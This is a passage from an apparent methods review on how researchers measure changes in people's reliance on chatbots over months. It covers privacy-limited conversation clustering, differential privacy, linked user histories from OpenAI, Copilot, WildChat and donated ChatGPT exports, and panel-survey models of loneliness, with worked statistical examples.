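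The ratings are less certain than such precise percentages suggest. Opus 4.5 came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is easy on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would do so for every conversation except the severe ones. Small error rates can also distort the figures for rare categories. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate. Other errors make the reported rates too low, because the first screening missed a little over 10% of the conversations rated moderate or severe.

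Several of the definitions also describe habits, with words like "regularly" and "systematically", but the model rated each conversation separately. Someone who keeps a single conversation open for weeks and asks Claude about every decision could receive a severe rating. If the same person opened a new conversation for each decision, each might be rated mild or none. The measured severity therefore depends partly on how people organise their chats. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, attribute it to privacy restrictions, and recommend that future studies analyse several sessions together.

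### A trend without the people behind it

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which it keeps longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

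A shift towards personal subjects cannot fully explain the rise, because the rate also increased within the riskiest subjects. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the same time, but the rise took several months, and an effect of the models alone should have appeared at once. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have been giving feedback. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer users would have complained about them, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the feedback.

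The data cannot separate these explanations. Tracking the same raters through the year would at least show whether individuals' rates had risen or only the mix of raters had changed.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a poor warning signal. Users rated conversations with potential for disempowerment more favourably than average, and did the same when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They gave below-average ratings only when other kinds of harm had actually occurred, and in those conversations they often expressed regret.

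### A thousand people or ten

Suppose 1,000 of a company's conversations last month were worrying. They might come from 1,000 people with one each or from ten people with 100 each, and the rate per conversation would be the same. In the first case the company may need to improve Claude's replies on some subject, while in the second ten users may be in serious trouble.

Sampling makes the two cases even harder to tell apart. A random 1% of conversations would contain about ten worrying ones in either case, coming from ten accounts in the first and, on average, about six in the second.

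Suppose a company analyses every conversation and then applies the minimum-account rule, discarding groups with fewer than 50 accounts. The results would include the 1,000 people with one conversation each but omit the ten heavy users, who produced just as many conversations in total. The rule protects the heavy users from exposure, but it also keeps analysts from learning that they exist.

Clio must count the accounts in each group to apply the rule, so Anthropic could publish that count beside the number of conversations with almost no extra work. Readers could then tell whether 1,000 conversations came from 60 accounts or from 1,000, though they still couldn't tell whether any of those users were getting worse.

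For safety investigations, Anthropic already switches off the account minimum and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. This helped staff find a network of accounts producing text for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Those accounts were all doing the same thing. Gradual change involves one account doing different things over time, so a program that groups conversations by similarity will put them in different groups, even if the privacy checks are removed.

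### Grouping people instead of conversations

A user-level tool would have to sample people first and then take all their conversations. This need not mean processing more text, since the full histories of 1% of users contain about as much text as 1% of all conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the study of Microsoft's Copilot, used both kinds of sample. One contained 175,061 conversations chosen at random from each day, and the other the histories of 11,905 users, with an average of 68 conversations each. To protect privacy, the researchers reported figures only for groups of more than 200 users.

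The facets would have to describe a person over time. For each month, a model could record how often the user asked for a verdict instead of options, or mentioned discussing a problem with someone else. The tool would have to keep the months separate, because a summary of the whole year would hide the change. For some facets, the model would also have to compare each month with earlier ones, for example to check whether the user now states as fact something they were unsure about in March.

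Companies have done simpler versions of this. OpenAI and its partners fitted trends to individual heavy users. *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (Anews, 2026) describes a study in which Anthropic compared survey answers from 2,192 people with their use of Claude. Time spent with Claude and number of conversations showed almost no relationship to well-being. But these measures are crude, since they count an hour of programming the same as an hour of asking whether to leave a partner.

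The next step would be to group the trajectories. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) does this within conversations. The researchers scored how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was at each of ten turns, then ran k-means on the sequences of scores and obtained four shapes: low risk, gradual escalation, early escalation and recovery. A user-level tool could do the same by scoring the user each month instead of the chatbot each turn.

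The four shapes are convenient descriptions more than natural types. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, where the maximum is 1, four groups scored 0.323 and three scored 0.305, so many conversations must lie near a boundary. When a conversation ended early, the researchers repeated its last score up to the tenth turn, and a check suggested that this did not create the main shapes. Doing the same in a study lasting months would be riskier, because it would record someone who stopped using Claude as stable when they might have recovered or moved to another chatbot.

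### What privacy per person would require

A year of someone's conversations reveals far more than any one of them, so a user-level tool needs stronger protection. Clio offers no mathematical guarantee, because Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply one to detailed written descriptions. The usual guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what an analyst publishes. For every possible result,

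P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so adding or removing one record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. Somebody who sees the result learns very little about whether that record was in the data.

*Urania* (2025) introduced what it describes as the first summarisation tool for chatbot conversations with this guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information can leak from such tools, explains that a single conversation can pull the centre of a group towards itself, and that its details can end up in the group's description. To protect against this, Urania adds random noise when it forms groups and again when it counts keywords in each one. A language model then writes the description from the most common keywords.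 This loses detail, since a list of keywords may show that people discussed a partner and a decision without showing who was deciding.

The guarantee is much weaker for heavy users if a "record" means one conversation. Removing one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all k of a person's conversations can change it by up to e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 and 200 conversations, the person's effective ε is 20, and the factor is about 485 million. This is a worst case, and the real leak could be far smaller, but the guarantee no longer offers any useful assurance. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that a user with several conversations can affect both how the groups form and the statistics for many of them.

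One solution is to add enough noise to hide everything a person contributed. In the simplest method, the scale of the noise is the largest change one person could make to a count, divided by ε. If ε is 0.1 and someone can contribute 200 conversations, the noise in a count of conversations has a scale of 200/0.1, or 2,000. Capping each person at ten conversations reduces the scale to 100, but discards most of the history that a long study needs.

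Counting people works much better because it needs less noise to protect privacy, and it also gives the count that matters for safety. If each person belongs to one trajectory group, adding or removing a person changes one count by one, and the noise has a scale of only 10. The published number of people with worsening trajectories would then usually be within about 30 of the true number, however much each of them wrote.

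Forming and describing the groups would also use up some of the privacy protection, because those steps need noise too. Privacy loss also adds up across repeated reports on the same people. Twelve monthly reports at ε = 0.1 give a total ε of 1.2, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a given result by a factor of about 3.3.

With noise of this size, a user-level report would clearly show 1,000 people on a worsening path, but ten would be hard to distinguish from none. Even a well-designed report would therefore miss the ten people with 100 worrying conversations each. To find them, a company would have to let authorised staff or an automated system examine individual accounts, as Anthropic already does for suspected abuse, or ask the users themselves.

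## Linking one person's conversations over months

A linked history is all of one user's conversations, joined by an identifier and sorted by date. It lets researchers compare a person's tenth month with their first, which clustering tools cannot do. So far, the results from linked histories seem to conflict. OpenAI found that most heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode showed steady or falling signs of emotional use. Microsoft's Copilot users hardly changed their habits, while 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories discussed more topics and disclosed more about themselves over time. Much of the conflict comes from differences in whom the researchers followed and what they counted.

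### Accounts, addresses and donated exports

Companies have the most reliable identifiers. OpenAI linked conversations by an internal user number. Microsoft used account logins and cookies, which are small files that let a website recognise a browser. Cookies cause some errors because a person who deletes them looks like a new user, and a couple sharing a laptop may look like one person. Even a perfect account record omits the person's conversations with other companies' assistants.

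Outside researchers often use a public dataset called WildChat. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, if they agreed to share their conversations. Researchers link these conversations by a hash of the user's internet address, a scrambled code that stays the same as long as the address does. But a person's address can change, and a whole office can share one. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), who compared WildChat with Microsoft's Copilot data, dropped hashes that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, or had more than 161 conversations. The 1.8 million remaining hashes averaged 1.4 conversations each, so most had only one conversation and can't be used to study change over time.

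Linking errors can hide real change or create the appearance of change. If one person's record is split in two, each half may be too short to show a trend. If a parent uses the family's internet connection in spring and a teenager uses it in summer, merging their conversations will make it look as if one user switched from asking about tax to asking about homework.

Users can also give researchers their own chat histories. Article 15 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories and donate them. ChatGPT also has an export feature, which *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used to collect 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

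Other researchers have collected data from more than one service. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gathered histories from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used data from 212 Indian users who donated their Google and YouTube histories along with their chatbot logs. These papers studied web search and privacy, but similar records would also help measure dependence. If someone stops asking ChatGPT about their health, a combined record could show whether they went back to a search engine or moved to another chatbot.

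Donors wrote most of their messages before they had heard of the study, so they had no reason to perform for researchers, while WildChat users knew from the start that they were sharing. But donors choose to take part, and they can delete embarrassing conversations first. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* also replaced names with generic labels to protect privacy, which makes it harder to tell whether a friend mentioned in March is the same one mentioned in June.

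### OpenAI's study of heavy voice users

In late 2024, Phang and colleagues studied Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk aloud with ChatGPT. They expected speech to encourage more emotional use than typing. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. But people choose for themselves whether to use voice or text, and the accompanying trial, which assigned one or the other at random, found no clear difference of this kind.

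To detect cues without reading the conversations, the researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers test for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. The other twenty test for more specific cues, but each runs only if a related broad classifier returns yes. This saves a great deal of computing, because most conversations have little emotional content. However, if the broad classifiers miss a reserved user's dependence, the narrow ones won't detect it either.

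Twelve of the narrow classifiers concern what the user writes or says, such as distress when ChatGPT is unavailable. Six concern the assistant's messages, for example whether it calls the user "honey". The other two concern exchanges between the user and the assistant, such as agreeing on a title like "girlfriend". The instructions tell the model to ignore fiction that the user wants help writing.

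The study covered about three months. Every day, the researchers ranked people by the number of voice messages they had sent and enrolled the top 1,000. Everyone enrolled stayed until the study ended, so the group grew as new people reached the top 1,000. A random sample of voice users served as a comparison. The classifiers worked only in English, and about 6,000 heavy users held more than 80% of their conversations in English.

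Heavy users showed every cue more often than the comparison group, and some cues more than twice as often. But for most classifiers, most heavy users showed the cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never, while the top tenth showed it regularly and a few people showed it in over half of their conversations.

In mid-November, the researchers also showed users a short questionnaire in ChatGPT and linked the 4,076 replies to accounts, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from the comparison group. Only a minority of either group called ChatGPT a friend, but heavy users were slightly more likely to do so and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Voice mode had started on phones, but the questionnaire appeared only on the website, so people who talked to ChatGPT only on their phones never saw it.

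About 400 heavy users had answered the questionnaire and held enough conversations in English for the classifiers. Those who called ChatGPT a friend sought support and expressed affection in a larger share of their conversations, which is evidence that the classifiers measure something users would recognise. But people answered only once, so these data cannot show whether they do this more often as they come to see ChatGPT as a friend.

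For each user, Phang and colleagues calculated the daily share of conversations that contained a given cue, then fitted a straight line through those shares to measure change. They did this only for people with at least 14 days of use, roughly half of the heavy users. Most of the lines were flat or falling, but a small share of users had rising ones.

### How steep a line can be by chance

Some users' lines would rise even if nobody changed. Imagine a user who has one voice conversation a day, with a constant 20% chance that it contains a cue. Each day's share is either 0% or 100%, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Over 14 consecutive days, the standard error of the slope is

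40/√(14(14²−1)/12) ≈ 2.7 points a day,

or about 34 points from the first day to the last. An apparent rise from 5% to 39% would therefore be quite ordinary for this user. With ten independent conversations a day, the typical error over the same fortnight would be about 11 points.

Shuffling the data is a good way to find out how many rising lines are due to chance. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) recommends this kind of test for online behaviour, in which the analyst randomises the data and checks whether the trend remains. Here, the analyst would put each user's days in random order, refit the lines and count the steep rises. If the real data contained many more steep rises than the shuffled data, some users' cues would really have increased.

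Falling lines outnumbered rising ones, and chance does not explain the imbalance. If the order of a user's days were random, rises and falls should be about equally common, because reversing the order turns a rise into an equal fall. Some of the imbalance may come from how people entered the study.

### Enrolment on a peak day

People who enter a study on an unusually busy day will probably be less busy afterwards, even if nothing about them has changed. This is regression to the mean. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the same quantity measured twice, with the same mean μ and the same spread both times. If they are linearly related with correlation ρ, then

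E[Y₂|Y₁] = μ + ρ(Y₁ − μ).

If voice users average 40 messages a day, the correlation between days is 0.5, and someone sends 240 messages on the day they enrol, the formula predicts that they will send 40 + 0.5 × 200 = 140 on a later day. The predicted drop of 100 messages a day doesn't require any change in the person's habits.

The formula applies directly to the number of messages, which is what OpenAI used to select people. It does not apply directly to the slopes, because they track the share of conversations with a cue. Regression affects that share only if it tends to be unusually high on the same days as the number of messages. Let r₁ be the correlation between a day's messages and the cue share on that day, and r₂ the correlation between that day's messages and the cue share later on. For someone whose messages were z standard deviations above the mean at enrolment, the expected fall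 in cue share is

(r₁ − r₂) × z × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the cue share.

If talkative people are more emotional in general, r₁ and r₂ are equal and the expected fall is zero. If people talk to ChatGPT all night because a relationship has just ended, the breakup temporarily raises both the number of messages and the cue share, and r₁ is larger. With r₁ = 0.2, r₂ = 0.1, z = 3 and σ = 20 points, the cue share would fall by 6 points, or 0.3 standard deviations. With ρ = 0.5, the number of messages would fall by 1.5 standard deviations, so the bias in the cue share is much smaller in this example. OpenAI could estimate both correlations from its daily records.

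An unusual enrolment day can still distort the trend a lot for people with short records, because the first and last readings affect the slope of a fitted line most. If the cue share is 50 points above normal on that day only, a line fitted to 14 daily readings shows a false fall of about 19 points, compared with about 5 points over 60 readings. Starting the line a week after enrolment would remove most of the problem with little downside.

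I think the timing of enrolment matters more than regression. As Phang and colleagues acknowledge, the study followed people only once they were already heavy users. Someone who grew attached to ChatGPT in October and reached the top 1,000 in December would start high and might stay there, which would show up as a flat line. The analysis also left out text conversations, so a user who switched from speaking about their troubles to typing about them would appear to be improving.

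The slopes are therefore reasonable evidence that emotional cues did not keep rising steeply in most heavy users' voice conversations. They provide little evidence about the period when those people were becoming heavy users, which is when dependence may have formed.

### False flags add up

False flags build up over conversations just as they do over messages. With an independent error rate of 1% per conversation, a user with 200 harmless conversations has a

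1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

chance of at least one false flag. Requiring five flags reduces the chance to about 5%, but for someone with 1,000 conversations it is about 97%. Any fixed number of flags eventually catches people just for using the product.

Phang and colleagues avoided this by using the share of each user's conversations that contained a cue, since a 1% error rate adds about one percentage point however many conversations the user has. At that error rate, a user with cues in fewer than 1% of conversations might have no real cues, but errors could not explain cues in more than half of a user's conversations.

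Long conversations cause a similar problem, because one false flag on any message can mark the whole conversation. The researchers tested a correction on the trial's conversations. If a conversation has N messages, m of which have flags, its score is the chance that K randomly chosen messages would include a flagged one:

1 − C(N−m, K)/C(N, K).

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N, and K is the length of a standard conversation. When K = 10, a conversation with 40 messages and one flag scores 0.25 instead of 1. The correction lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to the others', but the overall pattern stayed similar. The classifiers in the platform study read each conversation as a whole, so the correction would not apply directly there, but a longer conversation still offers more chances for a mistake. If someone's conversations grow longer over several months,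 their cue share may rise for that reason alone.

The classifier's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A novelist whose fiction confuses it may get false flags every day. When false flags cluster like this, fewer people get one, but those who do get many and look like serious cases. Real problems cluster too. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot replies from logs of delusional conversations and found that risky behaviours tended to recur in the next reply. For example, replies that reinforced attachment followed one another about seven times as often as they would by chance. Repeated flags deserve more attention than a single one, but someone still has to check whether the repetition comes from the user or the classifier.

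### When new users move the average

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users in January, and each seeks emotional support in 10% of their conversations. By June another 1,000 people have joined, and they seek support in 20% of theirs. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the overall rate has risen from 10% to 15%, even though no individual user's rate has changed.

The change in the average has two parts:

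(share of old users × their own change) + (share of new users × how far they differ from the old average).

In this example, the average rises by 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. It would rise by the same amount if the original users became less reliant, dropping from 10% to 8%, while the newcomers were at 22%. If the original users rose to 15% and the newcomers were at 5%, the average would stay at 10% and the company would miss the increase among its original users. People leaving can have similar effects.

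*Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) found that the average Reddit comment grew shorter over the years, even though people who stayed on the site wrote longer comments over time. Newer users started with shorter comments, and there were far more of them.

The threefold gap between population and individual changes in Copilot is a milder version of this. To follow people from their first use, Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everyone who had used Copilot between January and March 2024 and treated those who first appeared from April to September as new users. They sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus a group with 50 or more. They then divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the last quarter with the first.

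Users' sentences became 6–10% longer, and the share of tasks that Copilot completed rose by at most 2%. People used Copilot for about 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter than in the first. Frequent users differed from occasional ones from their earliest conversations, so experience with Copilot alone does not explain the difference. Among people who used Copilot for only a few days, those who joined later already showed the changes under way across all users.

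Some of the labels were unreliable. Two people who judged whether Copilot-style tasks in WildChat conversations were complete agreed on only 62% of them. If the labelling errors were equally common throughout, however, they would shrink the apparent changes in the population and in individuals by the same factor, so the ratio between the two would not change. More seriously, as Hicke and Tomlinson note, they averaged changes across users, so opposite changes could cancel out.

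### Early habits in WildChat

Hicke and Tomlinson also warn against treating WildChat users as typical. Even the least active devoted 14.5% of their conversations to programming and 21.6% to creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among the least active Copilot users. About 39% of conversations in the full dataset share their first 500 characters with at least 99 others, which suggests that software sent many of them. Most of the largest bursts of these matching conversations came after August 2024, so the comparison with Copilot used only earlier data.

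*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) uses WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, before those bursts. It follows 7,955 users, identified by hashed addresses, through about 140,000 sessions. For each opening message, it separates what the user wanted from how the user asked for it. For example, "please write a poem" and "please fix this code" are different requests with similar phrasing.

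Users' phrasing settled after about three to five sessions, but they kept making new kinds of request. The researchers estimated from fitted curves that a typical user had made about 14 kinds of request by the twentieth session but used only three or four kinds of phrasing. The settling largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's sessions, so it was not merely a result of having more data. Different users settled on different phrasing.

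Two findings are more relevant to dependence. People departed further from their usual phrasing when they wanted emotional support than for any other task. When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4, their phrasing became varied again, which suggests that a change of model can disrupt habits that look fixed.

The study gives much weaker evidence that early sessions cause later habits. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. But polite people would say "please" both early and late even if the early sessions had no influence. The statistical model allowed each user a different baseline, but early use of "please" is a fixed fact about each user, so the model cannot fully separate its effect from that baseline. Zhu and colleagues say their data cannot settle causal claims.

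### Three hundred donated histories

Karnam and colleagues studied only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants' histories averaged 714 days and about 460 conversations. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users would have qualified.

The researchers measured the range of topics with Shannon diversity, which is highest when someone divides their conversations evenly among many topics. It rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the index uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the increase is like going from about three equally common topics to five or six. Conversations with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, were more often about health and mental health and less often about programming than conversations with GPT-3.5.

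The share of participants who revealed some personal information also rose, from 60–70% in the early months to over 90% later. The share who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month grew from about 40% to nearly 70%.

Heavier use could account for much of this, because the chance of something happening at least once in a month rises with the number of conversations, as it does for false flags. Across the whole dataset, 35% of conversations included personal information. At that rate, someone with three conversations in a month has a 73% chance of disclosing something, and someone with six has a 92% chance, so disclosure could appear to spread without anyone becoming more open. The range of topics also tends to grow with the number of conversations, since a person who has two in a month can cover only two main topics. The rise in companion-like exchanges from 5.7% to 9.1% of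 the average participant's turns is better evidence of a change in how people used ChatGPT, because more use alone would not raise that share.

The mix of users may have changed as well. The early months contain only early adopters, who may have cared more about programming. The published trends cover the participants active in each month, so the fall in programming might partly reflect the interests of people who joined later. Since the researchers have complete histories, they could check this by comparing each person's second year with their first.

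In a smaller donation study, *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected a year of ChatGPT histories from 36 American undergraduates, whose use dropped during the holidays. If we fitted a line to their use from April to August, we might conclude that the students were becoming less dependent, when they were using ChatGPT less because they had no essays to write.

### Habits are not beliefs

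The findings conflict less than they appear to. Zhu and colleagues counted every kind of request a person had ever made, a total that can never fall. Hicke and Tomlinson counted the kinds of task in each quarter of a person's history, a number that can fall as the novelty wears off. Both findings could easily be true of someone who tries something new now and then but spends most of their time on a few favourite tasks.

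The products and periods also differ. The Copilot study covered six months of an assistant that people mostly used to look things up. The donated histories cover nearly three years in which ChatGPT gained better models and a more natural voice. People may keep their habits until the product changes. That would fit both results, as well as the renewed variety among people who moved to GPT-4. But none of these studies assigned a new model at random, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

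Most of the measures say little about influence. Someone could ask for the same news summary every morning for a year and gradually adopt its politics, without any change in topic or phrasing. Someone else could start using an assistant for cooking, tax and travel and keep every opinion they had. The measures closest to influence also have innocent explanations:

| What rises over time | What it might show | What else could explain it |
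|---|---|---|
| The user says they prefer ChatGPT to friends for emotional talk | Growing emotional dependence | A recent quarrel with a friend |
| ChatGPT uses pet names | A closer relationship | A new model, or a request from the user |
| The user treats ChatGPT as a companion | Growing attachment | More role-play, which made up 43% of companion conversations |
| The user follows ChatGPT's suggestions | Less control over the conversation | More offers of useful things, such as a shorter draft |

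Karnam and colleagues found a large change in the measure in the last row. Users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions in about 11% of conversations before GPT-4o and in almost 50% afterwards. The researchers counted a suggestion as followed if the user accepted it or supplied information that ChatGPT had asked for. This shows that ChatGPT influences what people talk about next, but accepting a suggestion, such as an offer to make a table, doesn't show that a user changed their mind. People were also least likely to follow suggestions when they used ChatGPT as an adviser, where its influence on decisions might matter most.

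In the donated histories, the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language, such as claims to be glad or sorry, roughly doubled from 30% to 60%, while the share of users' messages that seemed to treat it as human stayed between 20% and 30%. This is mildly reassuring because users did not simply copy the assistant's manner. However, the measure counted words like "you" and "please" as signs of treating ChatGPT as human, so it could easily miss a growing attachment in someone who had always been polite.

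To detect a change of belief, researchers would need to find the same person discussing the same question at different times. For example, a user might ask in January whether a vaccine is safe and say in June that it is not. Few people return to a question this directly, and even when they do, their conversations don't show what they read or heard elsewhere in between.

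## Panel surveys and natural experiments

A panel survey asks the same people the same questions in repeated rounds, called waves, so researchers don't have to wait for users to return to a subject. Researchers can also ask about events that people never mentioned to the assistant, such as a breakup or a new job. Most panels on chatbots so far have studied loneliness and well-being, where the main difficulty is telling whether chatbot use affects how people feel or the reverse. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a one-time survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Among those with few friends and relatives to confide in, heavier users had lower well-being, but a single survey could not show whether the heavy use or the low well-being came first.

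Loneliness may lead people to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonely, or both. Panel data can show which change comes first. In the first case, people should use chatbots more after becoming lonelier, and in the second, they should become lonelier after using chatbots more.

### A usual level and a temporary deviation

The traditional method is the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each score from the previous wave's scores on both measures. For example, it predicts loneliness in May from loneliness and chatbot use in January. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, explains a newer version, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which first splits each score into three parts. For person i at wave t,

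loneliness = μ_t + I_i + l_it.

Here μ_t is the average of all participants at that wave, I_i is how far the person usually is from the average, and l_it is a temporary deviation. If the average in May is 40 and someone who is usually 15 points above average scores 61, their deviation is 6. Chatbot use splits in the same way, which gives a deviation c_it. The model then predicts this wave's deviation in loneliness from the last wave's deviations:

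l_it = β·l_i(t−1) + γ·c_i(t−1) + d_it.

The coefficient β measures how much of a lonely spell carries over to the next wave, and d_it is what the model leaves unexplained. The coefficient of interest, γ, is positive if people who used chatbots more than usual for them later felt lonelier than usual. A matching equation for chatbot use tests whether feeling lonelier than usual predicts heavier use later.

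Subtracting the wave average removes anything that affects everyone equally, such as a dark winter. Subtracting each person's usual level removes the effect of stable traits such as shyness, provided that effect stays the same from wave to wave.

It might seem enough to control for a person's earlier loneliness, as the older model does, but a worked example shows why it isn't. Suppose shy people are lonelier and also keener on chatbots, while loneliness and chatbot use have no effect on each other. Half of the variation in each score comes from stable differences between people, these stable differences correlate at 0.6, and the rest is unrelated noise. A person's loneliness scores at two waves then correlate at 0.5, and loneliness correlates with chatbot use at 0.3, whether or not the two scores come from the same wave. The older model's coefficient for earlier chatbot use is

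(0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3)/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.16

standard deviations, so an analyst would conclude that chatbots make people lonelier when they do nothing. This happens because one loneliness score is a poor guide to how lonely someone usually is. Chatbot use is another sign of shyness, so it helps to predict later loneliness without causing it. In the random-intercept model, γ would be zero.

The newer model needs at least three waves. Two waves of two measures give ten variances and covariances, just enough to estimate the older model's ten unknowns. The newer model adds three unknowns for people's usual levels, making 13. With three waves, it has 20 unknowns and 21 variances and covariances to estimate them from. Usami cites a review of 270 studies, 39% of which had only two waves.

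One of the more encouraging results comes from *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026), which analysed three surveys of 1,200 Chinese students, taken about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third, although feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety. Hu used the older statistical model, so stable differences between students may explain part of these results. For example, students who tend to feel supported by everyone may also feel supported by a chatbot, and be less lonely for other reasons. Students who started with little support from other people showed no link between chatbot support and lower loneliness.

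### Four waves over a year

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed people four times, four months apart. In Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four, according to Hedrih (2026), *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. In each survey, 26–30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months. Social purposes included conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions, so someone who asked ChatGPT whether to change jobs could count as a social user.

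Chatbot use predicted a later rise in emotional isolation, which the study measured with a single question, and isolation predicted a later rise in use. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk calls the first effect small and the second similar in size. Random-intercept models and others can estimate links between such changes, but they differ in how well they remove stable traits.

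Folk avoids calling the result a "spiral" because other changes in people's lives could increase both chatbot use and loneliness. Even if each does increase the other, small effects would not produce a runaway spiral. Suppose 0.3 of any deviation in one measure carries over to the same measure at the next wave, and 0.05 carries over to the other. If someone's loneliness and chatbot use both rise one standard deviation above their usual levels, both will be 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35 standard deviations above at the next wave. After a year, or three waves, 0.35³ ≈ 0.04 remains. The feedback slightly slows the return to normal, but the deviations would keep growing only if the two carryover numbers added up to more than 1.

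Chatbot use had no significant effect on the study's broader measure of social connection. That measure is probably more reliable than the single question, but it may also have changed too little to reveal an effect. Usami reports that stable differences between Tokyo teenagers accounted for about 25% of the variation in their depressive symptoms and 75% of the variation in their body mass index. If social connection is more like body mass index, there would be little change over four months for chatbot use to explain. The lack of a significant effect on the broader measure therefore doesn't show that social use is harmless, but the evidence of harm comes from one question.

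The estimate of γ also depends mainly on a group much smaller than the full sample. About seven in ten participants reported no social use of chatbots at any given wave, and someone who never uses a chatbot socially provides no information about what happens when their use rises.

The interval between waves limits what the study could detect. If someone talked to a chatbot every night in January and felt isolated by February, the same survey would record both, but not which came first. An effect that lasted two weeks might not appear at the next wave.

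The random-intercept model assumes that each person has a fixed usual level, so it does not describe someone who becomes a little more dependent at every wave. Other models fit a sloping line to each person and analyse the deviations from it. Usami warns that this can remove the change that researchers want to explain. If a chatbot made someone steadily lonelier all year, the increase would become part of their line, and the deviations could show no effect. Usami recommends analysing the long-term paths and the wave-to-wave effects separately.

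### When life changes between waves

Even a well-fitted random-intercept model removes only the differences between people that stay constant over time. Suppose someone loses their job in spring and starts talking to a chatbot at once, but becomes lonely more slowly, as former colleagues stop calling. A panel would record unusually high chatbot use in spring and unusually high loneliness in summer, which is the pattern that a positive γ describes. Controlling for their loneliness in spring would not help much, because it had barely risen by then.

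Researchers call this time-varying confounding, and they can reduce it by asking participants about likely causes. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as moving home, breaking up, starting a relationship and becoming a parent. People who had been through a breakup tended to feel less socially connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more. Breakups therefore probably do not explain the findings, since an event must affect both social connection and chatbot use to create a false link between them. But a list of events is unlikely to capture a slowly deepening depression or a fading friendship.

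The problem is more serious when a study has only two waves. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users at the start tended to be heavier users at the end. People who used chatbots heavily at the end had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for their well-being a year earlier, and spent less time with other people in person. The researchers interpret this as support for the idea that AI companions displace human company.

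However, only the link between earlier and later chatbot use spans the year. The links between chatbot use, time with other people and well-being come from answers to the same follow-up survey. If someone became depressed halfway through the year, they might go out less, feel worse and talk to chatbots more, which would produce the same pattern. The first survey did not measure time spent with others, so the study can't show whether that time fell.

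Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later use. This result does not rule out harm from chatbots, because any harm may depend on continued use, and 108 of the 439 people had stopped using them by the second survey.

### Who stays in the study

Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants, mostly because people had left Prolific, the recruitment website. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return; each additional standard deviation of use at the start reduced the odds by about 37%. The researchers therefore used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning from their answers to the first survey and adjusts the results accordingly. This can reduce the bias but may not remove it if people left for reasons that the first survey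 did not measure.

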